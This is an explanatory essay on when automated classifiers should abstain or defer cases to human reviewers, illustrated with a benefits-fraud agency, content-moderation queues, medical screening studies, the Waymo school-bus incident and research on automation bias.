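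I would treat that last figure as a forecast, because Muric and Minton had no correct answers for the record pairs and calculated the expected errors from the system's own probabilities. Chow had shown in 1970 that an operator can work out a machine's error rate in much the same way, from how the number of rejections changes with the threshold, without identifying any errors. This shortcut is clever, but it would underestimate the errors of an overconfident system.

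### When the probabilities are only estimates

Chow's rule is optimal if the probabilities are right, but *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that nobody has exact probabilities in practice. An alternative is to try pairs of thresholds on past cases and keep the pair with the lowest total cost. The paper cites studies in which this did better than Chow's rule on real data. It also describes versions that cap the share of cases the system may leave undecided, overall or separately for positives and negatives.

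The scores don't have to be accurate everywhere. As Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out, once a probability is above the upper threshold, its exact value makes no difference to the decision. They turn the problem into two ordinary classification problems, each with a single threshold. The agency could train one classifier to predict whether a claim's probability is above 0.20 and another to predict whether it is above 0.978, and send the claim to a caseworker when only the first gives a positive result.

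More fundamentally, the confidence score may be the wrong basis for deciding when to abstain. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) recounts an argument by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri that abstaining below a confidence threshold is generally suboptimal unless the classifier is already the best possible one. A simple model may be wrong with high confidence about a whole type of case, and no confidence threshold will pick those cases out. Cortes et al. proposed training a separate "rejector" that takes the case itself as input and learns when the classifier is unreliable.

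Muric and Minton reply, in effect, that thresholds are simpler and have worked well even for deep neural networks. But a separate model can do much better than a threshold when the confidence signal is poor, as Alves and Vermeersch found with their trained predictor. An agency with a well-calibrated fraud score has less to gain from a second model, and would need examples of the first model's mistakes to train one.

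### The risk–coverage curve

Coverage is the share of cases the system decides by itself. Risk here is the error rate among those cases. A team can plot risk against coverage by ranking past cases by confidence and removing the least certain ones a few at a time.

Imagine a system that decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong:

| Least certain cases removed | Coverage | Errors left | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
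| 0 | 100% | 50 | 5.0% |
| 200 | 80% | 20 | 2.5% |
| 400 | 60% | 10 | 1.7% |

Removing the first 200 cases avoids 30 errors, and removing the next 200 avoids only 10. If the confidence scores were useless, each group of 200 would contain about 10 errors and the risk would stay at 5% however many cases the team removed. The curve is therefore a good way to compare two systems, even if they have the same overall accuracy.

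Engineers were drawing similar curves by the early 1990s. *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters* (Geist and Wilkinson, 1992) analysed the results of a contest in reading handwritten digits, held in connection with the US census. More than 25 organisations submitted a confidence score with each answer. A formula with three adjustable numbers described how the error rate fell as the rejection rate rose from zero to 15%.

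A team can't use the curve alone to choose how many cases the system should decide, because the curve leaves out the cost of the undecided cases. For example, a system that decides only one very easy case has a risk of zero. The usual version of the curve also counts all errors equally. The agency should plot the average cost of the decided claims instead of their error rate, then add the cost of the reviews.

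### What the guarantees cover

A risk–coverage curve describes past cases. Some methods go further and offer a guarantee about new ones.

**Conformal prediction** gives each case a set of possible classes instead of a single answer. The team takes cases with known answers that it didn't use for training and scores how badly the model's output fits each case's true class, for example as 1 minus the probability the model gave that class. It then finds the cutoff that 95% of these scores don't exceed, with a small adjustment for sample size. For a new case, the set includes every class whose score doesn't exceed the cutoff. The agency could pay a claim if its set contains only "valid", stop it if the set contains only "fraud", and send it to a caseworker if the set contains both or neither.

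The true class will be in the set at least 95% of the time, on average, even if the model's probabilities are poor. This guarantee holds only if the known and new cases are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same population in no particular order. It would no longer hold if a flood changed what honest claims look like.

The guarantee also covers all cases together, so the error rate can be higher for some of them. A set containing both classes can't be wrong, so if 20% of claims get such a set, all the errors fall among the other 80%, where the error rate could be 6.25%. The problem is worse for rare classes, because the agency can miss every fraud and still be right 98% of the time. Calibrating on frauds and valid claims separately makes the 95% hold for each. But 5% of 9,800 valid claims is 490, so the agency could still wrongly stop as many claims as it did with the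 original screen.

**Selective-risk methods** limit the error rate among the cases the system decides. The team chooses a maximum rate, then uses a sample of known cases to look for a threshold at which there is strong enough evidence that the system will stay below that rate. This is closer to what an agency wants, but it needs a lot of data. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of decisions are wrong, a team would have to check 299 of them without finding an error, and more if it tried several thresholds. For a limit of 2.2%, which is the chance of error at the agency's upper threshold, it would need about 134 correct stops in a row. Ten thousand claims contain only 200 frauds, and many of those will score below that threshold, so the agency may need several batches. These methods also assume that future cases will resemble the sample.

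### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar ones

Chow assumed that the engineer knew how often each character produced each signal. Under that assumption, the only reason to reject a character is that it is ambiguous, such as one that could be a three or an eight. A real system also receives cases unlike any in its training data, such as a character from another alphabet.

The agency's review band catches only ambiguous claims. If half of past claims with an irregular income and two addresses were fraudulent, a good model will score the next such claim at about 0.5, and a caseworker will review it. But the first claims under a new benefit rule, like the claims after the flood, could score well outside the band. To catch those, the agency needs to check separately how closely a claim resembles the training data, for example by measuring its distance from the nearest past claims. Mao cites work that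 tries to combine this check with abstention in a single method.

Ambiguous and unfamiliar claims also need different treatment afterwards. More training data of the same kind won't resolve an ambiguous claim, but a phone call or a bank statement might. An unfamiliar claim may be clear to a specialist who knows the new rule, and the specialist's answers can be added to the training data so that similar claims are no longer unfamiliar. A sudden rise in unfamiliar claims is a reason to check whether the model is still fit for use, while a steady flow of ambiguous ones is normal.

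### When not deciding does harm

Google's eye-screening trial in Thailand is a well-known example of abstention going badly. The system looked for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, in photographs that nurses took at local clinics. It could give a result within minutes, whereas patients had previously waited weeks for a specialist to read the photograph. But it did not grade images of poor quality. Google researchers who studied the clinics reported in 2020 that the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images in the first six months. Many clinics couldn't darken the room enough to take a good photograph.

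Giving no result for a blurred image was technically sensible, but the protocol sent patients with unreadable images to a specialist elsewhere on another day, which could mean a long journey and lost wages. Nurses found this frustrating when they thought the photograph showed a healthy eye. Google later changed the protocol so that specialists reviewed rejected images alongside patients' records before deciding who needed to travel.

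The cost of a review includes any harm the person suffers while the case is undecided. The agency's $200 covers only the caseworker's time, and is the right figure only if the claimant goes on receiving payments during the review. If the agency suspends payment instead, and the wait does $1,000 of harm to a claimant with a valid claim, the cost of a review rises to $200 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000. The band of scores sent to review then shrinks to between 0.60 and 0.975. For a claim scored 0.5, a review would now cost $700 on average, while paying the claim without one would cost $500. If payments continue during the review, some money will go to fraudsters, but for most claims in the band that loss seems likely to be smaller than the harm from suspending payment.

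### Groups that gain less from abstention

Abstention can lower the overall error rate while raising it for some people. Here is an invented example in which a system leaves its least certain fifth of cases undecided:

| | Errors with no abstention | Errors among undecided cases | Errors among decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 40 of 200 | 10 of 800 (1.3%) |
| Self-employed | 30 of 100 (30%) | 2 of 20 | 28 of 80 (35%) |
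| Everyone | 80 of 1,100 (7.3%) | 42 of 220 | 38 of 880 (4.3%) |

Most of the model's mistakes about employees are low-confidence predictions, so abstaining removes them. It makes most of its mistakes about self-employed people with high confidence, perhaps because it has learned to treat irregular income as a sign of fraud. Abstaining therefore leaves those mistakes in place, and the self-employed cases left undecided are ones the model would usually have got right.

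Jones, Sagawa and colleagues at Stanford reported in 2020 that, across five real datasets of images and text, letting models abstain often widened the gaps in accuracy between groups. Sometimes it lowered accuracy for the group that was already worst off. These problems arose mainly when models relied on a pattern that held for most cases but not for that group.

The same researchers partly solved this problem by training models to have similar accuracy in every group before any abstention. Abstaining then improved accuracy for every group. Other researchers have built fairness into the abstention rule itself, and Mao lists a method by Schreuder and Chzhen (2021) that aims to abstain without creating disparities. These methods require data on which group each case belongs to, at least during development, and an agency may not record it. Even with equal error rates, self-employed people would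 wait for a caseworker twice as often as others if their claims fell in the review band twice as often.

### Defaults when the system is unsure

Many systems have no human reviewer, so their designers must choose a default for uncertain cases. ChatGPT estimates whether each account belongs to someone under 18, using signals such as the account's age, the times of day the user is active and the age the user gave. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), if the system isn't confident or lacks information, it applies the safeguards for teenagers, which reduce exposure to content such as graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play and depictions of self-harm. An adult who gets the teenage version by mistake can prove their age with a selfie through Persona, an identity-checking company.

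This default in effect sets a low threshold for treating someone as a teenager, which implies that failing to protect a teenager is much worse than restricting an adult. OpenAI's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* openly puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers, and acknowledges that asking for an ID, which OpenAI may do in some cases or countries, compromises adults' privacy.

The age check works like a review, except that the user does the work. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* argues that many adults mind the extra click less than being misread by a chatbot and having to hand over personal details to correct it. The mistake can also come late. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that an updated prediction may move an account out of the adult version. When users bear most of the burden of a review, a company has less reason to keep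 the uncertain group small. OpenAI's announcement gives no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how many adults the age check inconveniences for each teenager it protects.

I think the default is defensible because an adult can reverse the mistake fairly quickly, while a harmed teenager may not recover as easily. A similar default at the benefits agency, stopping payment whenever the software is unsure, would be much harder to defend.

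### Rewarding language models for not answering

Language models can abstain by answering "I don't know", but most benchmarks discourage it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues attribute this partly to benchmark scoring, which usually gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of a point, and one that abstains has none, so developers who train for high scores end up with models that guess.

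Sayin, Yang and colleagues make the same complaint about classifiers in *Rethinking and Recomputing the Value of Machine Learning Models*. Most of the business systems they have seen pass uncertain cases to a person. In customer support, for example, misdirecting a customer is worse than handing them to a human agent. Choosing a model for such a system by its accuracy treats a wrong answer as no worse than no answer. They found that this can lead a company to choose a model that does more harm than good, and that a simple, old model can be worth more than a complex, poorly calibrated one.

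The remedy Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence target *t* in the test's instructions and to deduct *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, while "I don't know" still scores zero. A model that is right with probability *p* then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

points for answering, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. This is Chow's rule again, with the penalty as the cost of an error. A target of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, and a target of 0.9 means a penalty of 9, the same as the agency's cost ratio. (For 0.75 the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) Even at a target of 0.5, guessing a birthday would lose about 0.99 points on average.

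Kalai and colleagues want the most widely used benchmarks to adopt this marking, because a few extra tests for hallucination won't change much if the main leaderboards still reward guessing. The proposal would also help people who build systems to sort cases, since different uses need different targets and a model that responds properly to a stated penalty could serve all of them. Developers can easily test whether a model does this by giving it the same questions with several different penalties and checking whether it answers fewer of them, and gets a larger share of those right, as the penalty rises.

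## Choosing which cases people should review when reviewers are few

An abstention rule selects cases only by how uncertain the system is, which assumes that whoever gets the case next will decide it well. Suppose the agency's software gives two claims a score of 0.7. The first claimant may be living with an undeclared partner, which a caseworker can check with a phone call and a look at the tenancy agreement. The second claimant's identity document may be forged, and the caseworker has only the same blurred scan that the software had. Only the first claim is worth a caseworker's time, even though the software is equally uncertain about both.

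Deferral means passing a case to a person because that person will probably decide it at lower cost. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) illustrates how this differs from abstention with a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The model is often wrong about melanomas without pigment, so under an abstention rule it would pass all of them to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, patients are better off with the model's unreliable answer. For illnesses the doctor knows well, the model should hand over cases even when it is fairly confident.

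The agency should therefore refer a claim to a caseworker when

cost of the review + expected cost of the caseworker's errors < expected cost of the software's best decision.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

The review band of 0.20 to 0.978 in the previous section assumed faultless caseworkers. Suppose instead that a caseworker wrongly stops 5% of the valid claims she reviews and misses 20% of the frauds. At $200 a review, sending her a claim with a probability *p* of being fraudulent costs

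$200 + (1 − *p*) × 5% × $9,000 + *p* × 20% × $1,000 = $650 − $250 × *p*.

| Probability of fraud | Cost of paying | Cost of stopping | Cost of review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | $300 | $6,300 | $575 | Pay |
| 0.52 | $520 | $4,320 | $520 | Pay or review |
| 0.70 | $700 | $2,700 | $475 | Review |
| 0.90 | $900 | $900 | $425 | Review |
| 0.97 | $970 | $270 | $408 | Stop |

The band shrinks to scores between 0.52 and about 0.954. It shrinks far more at the lower end, because many of the claims there are valid and reviewing each valid claim now carries a 5% risk of a $9,000 mistake. Even if her reviews were free, the agency should pay any claim scored below 0.36 without showing it to her.

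In general, if a review costs *r* and the reviewer wrongly acts on a share *a* of negative cases and misses a share *b* of positive ones, the two thresholds are

lower threshold = (*r* + *a* × C_FP) ÷ (*a* × C_FP + (1 − *b*) × C_FN)

upper threshold = ((1 − *a*) × C_FP − *r*) ÷ ((1 − *a*) × C_FP + *b* × C_FN).

Having this caseworker review all 670 flagged claims would cost $410,500 in total, compared with $200,000 for paying every claim. She would wrongly stop about 24.5 of the 490 valid claims, at a cost of $220,500. Her time would cost another $134,000, the frauds she missed $36,000, and the frauds the screen never flagged $20,000. The flagged claims have an average fraud probability of only 27%, so most of them probably belong below the band.

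All of this assumes that she is equally reliable at every score, which is unlikely. A valid claim that scores 0.9 must look a lot like fraud, and she may well be fooled too. A review at 0.9 would still be worthwhile if she wrongly stopped up to 58% of the valid claims with that score, but at 0.6 the limit is about 8%. The next section covers why reviewers err.

### Learning when to defer

If a reviewer is better at some cases than others, the agency could train a model to predict which ones. Madras and colleagues called this "learning to defer". Training penalises the model for its own error if it decides a case, and for the person's error if it passes the case on. This favours keeping the cases the model handles better than the person does. Madras and colleagues prove that if the person's expected loss is the same on every case, learning to defer reduces to ordinary abstention with a fixed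 penalty. Their simplest version puts two thresholds on the score of an existing model. A more flexible version also uses the details of the case, so it could learn to treat the undeclared partner and the blurred document differently.

The researchers had trouble getting records of real decisions, so they tested the method on simulated decision-makers. One was accurate and had extra information, one was strongly biased, and one was unreliable about certain groups. They report that the method made the combined decisions more accurate, fairer, or both. It can improve fairness by taking a reviewer's bias into account. If a doctor is biased against some patients, for example, the model can decide more of those patients' cases instead of passing them to the doctor.

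Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, put the idea into practice with a fairly small change to ordinary training, adding "defer" to the classes the model can choose. The model always earns credit for the right class, and it also earns credit for "defer" on past cases the person got right. They prove that, given enough data and a flexible enough model, this leads to the best rule when all errors cost the same, which is to defer whenever the person is more likely to be right than the model's best guess. A fee for each referral is easy to add, and a more general version allows errors to have different costs.

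Mozannar and Sontag show how a more obvious approach can go wrong when the classifier is simple. That approach trains the classifier first, then trains a second model to predict when the expert will be right. Each case goes to the classifier or the expert, depending on which model is more confident. In their example, the cases fall into two groups, the expert is perfect on the larger one, and the classifier can only draw a straight line between the classes. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and will probably do badly on both. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, the expert can handle the larger group and the line can be fitted to the smaller one, where a straight line works well.

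Later researchers found that the guarantee does not hold for models of a limited form, where the 2020 training method can miss a perfect combination of classifier and deferral rule even when one exists. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) give training methods that avoid this problem, including when there are several experts with different costs. For a benefits agency, however, the data is probably a bigger obstacle than the mathematics.

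Each past case needs to include its details, the true answer and the person's own decision. Many agencies record the caseworker's decision as the outcome, so their records don't show when the caseworker was wrong. To find out how often caseworkers err, the agency would need someone else to investigate a sample of their decisions thoroughly. The sample also can't be too small. If a caseworker wrongly stopped 10 out of 200 valid claims, her true error rate on valid claims could plausibly be from 3% to 9%. At a score of 0.6, that range is wide enough to change whether the claim should go to her.

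The problem grows with several reviewers, because standard methods need every reviewer's answer on every training case. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of answers needed by asking at most one expert about each case, and mostly about cases where the deferral rules still under consideration disagree. They matched the accuracy of the standard approach with fewer than 40% of the queries, but their method still needs the true answer for every case. Madras and colleagues suggest saving effort by pooling decisions from many people, since people tend to make similar mistakes. This would give the agency a model of its typical caseworker, but not of its best or worst one.

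### CoDoC

The best-known medical example is CoDoC, which researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research published in 2023. It learns when to rely on a diagnostic AI without changing the AI itself. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) explain in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* that CoDoC needs three inputs for each past case: the AI's score, a clinician's reading of the image, and the true diagnosis, for example from a biopsy. It estimates how accurate the AI is compared with clinicians at each score. It then accepts the AI's decision at scores where the AI is more accurate, typically the very low and very high ones, and sends cases with scores in between to a clinician. CoDoC doesn't need the images themselves, and a few hundred cases are usually enough to train it.

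The researchers tested CoDoC on past mammograms from Britain, where two readers examine each scan and a further step settles their disagreements. CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than this process at the same false-negative rate, and reduced clinicians' work by 66%. It did miss some cancers, but no larger a share than the existing process did, so Dvijotham and Cemgil's description of the result as "without missing any true positives" is easy to misread. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, the gains were smaller and less consistent, with CoDoC cutting false positives by 5% to 15% for three of the five commercial AI systems tested.

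These results come from historical data and did not affect any patient's care. The clinicians had read the scans as part of their normal work. They might read differently if they saw only the scans with middle scores and knew that these were difficult for the AI. Dvijotham and Cemgil call the work theoretical and say that hospitals would need to study how clinicians behave with such a system. A later section covers clinical trials of related ways to route mammograms.

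CoDoC also decides from the score alone. That keeps it simple and is why it needs so few cases, but it would treat the agency's two claims scored 0.7 the same way.

### When each knows something different

Under deferral, either the person or the machine decides each case. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) object in *To Ask or Not to Ask* that this wastes information when the person and the machine each have some that the other lacks.

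In a toy example, a patient has one of four conditions, and two yes-or-no facts together determine which. The machine gets only the first fact, which might come from the patient's vital signs. The doctor uses only the second, which might come from talking to the patient. Each fact rules out two conditions, so the machine and the doctor must each guess between the remaining two, and each is right half the time. A deferral rule only chooses whose guess to use, so it can't do better than 50% either. But if the doctor gave the machine the second fact, the machine would be right every time.

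Their alternative is to train a second model that takes the person's input along with the original data, and to ask for that input only when it is likely to help. The input could be a verdict, a test result, a written note or a statement of how sure the person is.

The evidence that this helps in practice is weaker than the toy example suggests. Pugnana and colleagues tried it on about 4,400 chest X-rays, each examined for four conditions by at least three doctors. The task was to tell whether the patient was healthy. The model did no better than ordinary deferral when it received only a doctor's verdict, but accuracy improved by up to about 5% when it received the share of doctors who had reported each condition.

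That 5% is limited evidence for two reasons. First, the richer input combined several doctors' opinions, whereas ordinary deferral got a single simulated verdict, so some of the gain may come from consulting more doctors. Second, the gain was largest when the system asked for help with 90% of the X-rays, and the combination beat both the doctors and the machine only when the system asked about at least 95%. An organisation with few reviewers couldn't review that many.

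The objection still seems right for many benefit claims. A caseworker who phones a claimant may learn one decisive fact, such as the date a partner moved out, and the software may be better at combining that fact with the rest of the file. The agency could have caseworkers record what they find as well as what they decide, then test whether rescoring claims with those findings helps.

*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train a system to choose both who decides a case and what extra information that decision-maker gets, with a fee for each. The information is worth buying for a given expert if it reduces that expert's expected loss by more than the fee. For a claim scored 0.9, the error-prone caseworker's mistakes cost $225 on average. If a bank record halved her error rates, it would be worth up to about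 $112 for that claim. The same record would be worth less for a colleague who rarely makes mistakes.

### A limit on reviews works like a price

Review capacity is the number of cases reviewers can examine properly in a given time. When more claims are worth reviewing than reviewers can handle, the agency should rank them by how much a review would save and work down the list until the time runs out. The saving from the last review is then the cutoff, and claims where a review would save less don't get one.

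Suppose the caseworkers are faultless again, and the last claim they have time for saves $400 after the $200 for their time. Each review now in effect costs $600, because reviewing one claim means giving up a $400 saving on another. The lower threshold rises to 600 ÷ 1,000, or 0.60, and the upper one falls to 1 − 600 ÷ 9,000, or about 0.933. The same calculation works for the caseworker who makes mistakes:

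| Added price per review | Band, faultless caseworker | Band, caseworker who errs |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.20–0.978 | 0.52–0.954 |
| $200 | 0.40–0.956 | 0.68–0.931 |
| $400 | 0.60–0.933 | 0.84–0.909 |
| $600 | 0.80–0.911 | No reviews |

As the price rises, the band narrows toward 0.9, where a review saves the most. For the caseworker who makes mistakes, the band disappears once the added price exceeds $475, the most that any of her reviews can save.

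Pugnana and colleagues prove a general version of this. When people can review only a limited share of cases, the best rule is to request review whenever the expected improvement exceeds a cutoff, set so that the requests just fit the limit. The agency can find its cutoff from past claims. If caseworkers can review 100 claims a week, it calculates the saving from reviewing each claim in a typical week and uses the hundredth largest as the cutoff.

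The price also helps the agency decide whether to hire. If it is $400, one more review would save the agency and its claimants $400 more than it costs, which is a good argument for hiring another caseworker. The argument weakens with each hire, because the new staff work on claims further down the list.

The ranking changes if the agency has ruled out automatic stops, because every unreviewed claim is then paid and a review saves more the higher the score. A faultless review of a claim scored 0.99 would save $790, whereas it would cost more than it saved if the software could stop the claim by itself. Without automatic stops, the agency should start with the highest scores and work down. With an added price of $400, it would review every claim scored above 0.60.

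### Queues

A fixed band works only if cases arrive steadily. Suppose 150 claims a week fall into the band and caseworkers can review 100. The backlog grows by 50 a week, so after ten weeks 500 claims are waiting and a new one waits five weeks. The caseworkers could speed up by examining each claim less carefully, but their error rates would rise and the agency would have to recalculate the band.

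Reviewers are especially scarce in content moderation. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites figures from Facebook of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in the spring of 2023, or four million posts a month for each reviewer. The platform's software first decides whether to leave a post up or take it down, then whether to queue it for human review. When a reviewer becomes free, the software picks which post they see next.

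While a post waits for review, the software's first decision stands, so a harmful post it left up keeps collecting views and a harmless post it took down stays hidden. Most posts attract attention only briefly, and reviewing one after people have stopped looking does no good. Adding a post to the queue also delays the posts behind it, which a fixed review band doesn't take into account.

Lykouris and Weng describe how fixed thresholds fail to adjust to reviewers' workload. When many borderline posts arrive at once, reviewers reach most of them too late, and when few arrive, reviewers have spare time they could have used to correct mistakes on posts just outside the band. Fixed thresholds on a post's average expected harm can also send reviewers the wrong posts. One kind of post may always be very slightly harmful, so the software's decision hardly matters. Another may be harmless on average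 but include an occasional death threat. Reviewers can do much more good by checking the second kind, even though it is further from the borderline.

For each new post, the method compares the harm a review could prevent with the number of similar posts already in the queue. The harm is the expected cost of the software's mistake per period multiplied by how long people will go on seeing the post. The number of similar posts represents the delay the new post would cause. The post joins the queue if the harm, after weighting, is at least as large as that number, so the standard for getting a review rises when reviewers are busy.

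In a simulation with two kinds of post, reviewers had enough time for fewer than two-thirds of the posts on average, and much less in every fifth period. The method's losses stayed close to those of an idealised benchmark in which reviews happen immediately. Five simpler policies did much worse, and their losses generally grew in proportion to how long posts stayed in view. One of the five used exact forecasts of arrivals and staffing but not the number of posts waiting. Reviewers in the simulation never made mistakes, so the results show that watching the queue helps, but not how much a real platform would gain.

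### How long the queue has to be before the system stops asking

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) works out the best rule for when a language model should pass a question to busy experts. The model should defer when the expected cost of its own error exceeds the marginal cost of a review, which includes the expert's fee and the extra waiting the question causes, now and later.

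In their experiments, a wrong answer costs 1, an expert review costs 0.25, and each question costs 0.03 for every round it waits. The experts finish a question in 35% of rounds. If there were no waiting, the model should defer any answer with more than a 25% chance of being wrong. With waiting costs but an empty queue, the threshold is about 31%. With four questions already waiting, it is about 65%, even if no more arrive. So the system should sometimes give an answer that is more likely wrong than right. That may be acceptable for a quiz, but a hospital in this position would do better to hire more experts or stop using the model for those questions.

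Saketos and colleagues tested the rule with small open models from the Qwen family on two sets of mathematics problems and one of medical exam questions. They measured confidence by the agreement among 20 answers to each question. On mathematics, agreement was a fairly good guide, and a system that treated it as the probability of being right did about as well as their basic learning method. On the medical questions, agreement was a poor guide. Even when all 20 answers were the same, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. On those questions, trusting the confidence score exceeded the cost of the best possible policy by 20 to 65 times as much as their best learning method did.

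Taking account of the queue also made a large difference, but only when experts were slow. When they could answer each question before the next one arrived, no queue formed. As in the work on content moderation, the experts were always right, in this case because their answers were simply the known correct ones.

### Which case to review next

According to *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025), platforms use three main rules to decide which posts people review first. The first ranks posts by how likely they are to violate the platform's policies. The second ranks them by how many views they are getting now, and the third by how many they are likely to get in future, with both weighting the views by the chance of a violation.

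All three can waste reviews on posts that would soon have stopped doing harm. In one of the paper's examples, a text post and a video arrive in each period, and reviewers have time for one post. An unreviewed text does 2 units of harm in each of five periods, or 10 in all. An unreviewed video does 3 units in its first period. After that, half of the videos do no more harm, while the other half go viral and do 6 units in each of the next four periods, so a video does 15 units on average.

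Rules based on current or expected future harm both put every new video first. Reviewers never get to the texts, and the harm averages 10 units per period. Waiting one period to see whether each video goes viral works better. Reviewers then spend half their time on videos that have gone viral and the other half on texts. Each video does its initial 3 units of harm, and the half of the texts that go unreviewed do 10 each, for an average of 8 units per period.

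The practical version of this idea caps the future views that count towards a post's priority. If a post becomes popular, reviewers can still deal with it later using one review, so an enormous but unlikely audience shouldn't move it to the front now. Gocmen and colleagues, two of whom work at Meta, tested the method on real viewing histories of YouTube videos with invented probabilities that each video broke the rules. The method reduced views of rule-breaking content by at least 3.6% compared with existing practice, or gave the same protection as existing practice with 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours. The percentage saving in hours is much larger because the last reviews on the list each prevent very little harm, so a platform needs many of them to make up a 3.6% difference in views.

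When a benefit payment is stopped, the harm to the claimant tends to grow with the wait, so a caseworker who always takes the newest or easiest claim could leave the people in most trouble until last. If payments continue during the review, delay mostly costs the agency money, so it makes more sense to start with the largest suspicious payments.

### Cases nobody reaches

When there are more cases than reviewers can handle, the designers have to decide what happens to those that never get a review. The agency's cheapest policy for these claims is the original one, which pays those that score below 0.9 and stops the rest. If the agency has ruled out automatic stops, the cheapest policy is to pay every unreviewed claim. The agency could apply whichever policy it uses to any claim that has waited longer than a fixed time.

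The worst choice is probably to suspend payment until someone reviews the claim. In the earlier example of a ten-week backlog, 500 people would be waiting without money. Even if only one in five had a valid claim, 100 honest people would each lose five weeks' income because the agency had too few caseworkers. HMRC made a similar mistake in the 2025 rollout of its travel-data scheme.

The system also can't learn from cases that nobody reviews, because only a review shows whether its decision was right. In a second simulation by Lykouris and Weng, one kind of post was harmful 95% of the time, but another kind always had the longer queue and took up all the reviewers' time. Over 100,000 periods, a standard learning method sent reviewers none of the first kind, so it never learned to take those posts down. Lykouris and Weng fix this by reserving one priority place in the queue, whatever the backlog,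 for a post whose label would give the system new information.

Saketos and colleagues had the same problem. One version of their system estimated the model's accuracy from a simple average of past reviews. A few lucky early results could make that estimate too high, and the system would then stop requesting the reviews that could correct it. Their main method sets the estimate lower than the results so far suggest, and narrows the gap only as more reviews come in. This uses up scarce expert time early on, when the system has the least information about its own mistakes.

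## How well human reviewers catch the system's errors

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. An empty driverless Waymo car coming the other way stopped for the bus, then sent a question to a remote assistance worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

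This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board. There was no crash. The car correctly stopped and referred the question to a worker, as intended, but the worker's wrong answer led it to pass the bus. The board has not yet determined why the worker said no. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the worker replied.

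A wrong "yes" from the worker would have delayed an empty car for a minute or so, but a wrong "no" could have killed a child, so Waymo could require two people to say "no" before a car moves. According to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo says that none of the Austin incidents caused a collision and that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers. In November 2026, however, the US road-safety regulator began to examine whether Waymo's software fix of late 2025 had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said the fix was complete.

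### Why reviewers make mistakes

Reviewers can go wrong in several ways, which need different remedies:

| Problem | What happens | How an experiment can isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | A person accepts a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong | Give the same people cases with and without wrong advice |
| Anchoring | The first figure a person sees pulls their judgement towards it, whatever its source | Measure how far people move from their own estimate towards the figure |
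| Low-prevalence effect | People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare | Change the share of positive cases |
| Fatigue | Performance declines over a long session | Compare early cases with late ones |

Automation bias produces omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and commission errors, in which a person acts on the machine's wrong recommendation. Neither fits the Austin case well, because the car sent a question without a suggested answer.

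### Automation bias

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) describes a British experiment in which ten breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms without help, then read the same ones six weeks later with a commercial AI system marking suspicious areas. The mammograms included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median share of these cancers that readers found fell from 71% when they worked alone to 39% when they saw the AI's marks.

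The AI's false alarms did less damage. On 14 healthy scans that the AI had wrongly marked, the share that the median reader correctly cleared rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. Since everyone read the scans unaided first, both changes could come partly from a general reluctance to recall women in the second round. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers advise developers to set thresholds so that the AI misses few cancers, because readers may dismiss a false alarm.

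Experts also make commission errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level needed for one kind of DNA test. In about 7% of the assisted estimates, a person who had been right alone followed incorrect AI advice and got it wrong. Overall, though, the AI made their estimates more accurate.

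An older study, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), reports much larger figures. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, about 80% of their ratings were correct. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 20% for inexperienced radiologists and 46% for very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the figures can't be applied directly to clinics because the AI was simulated.

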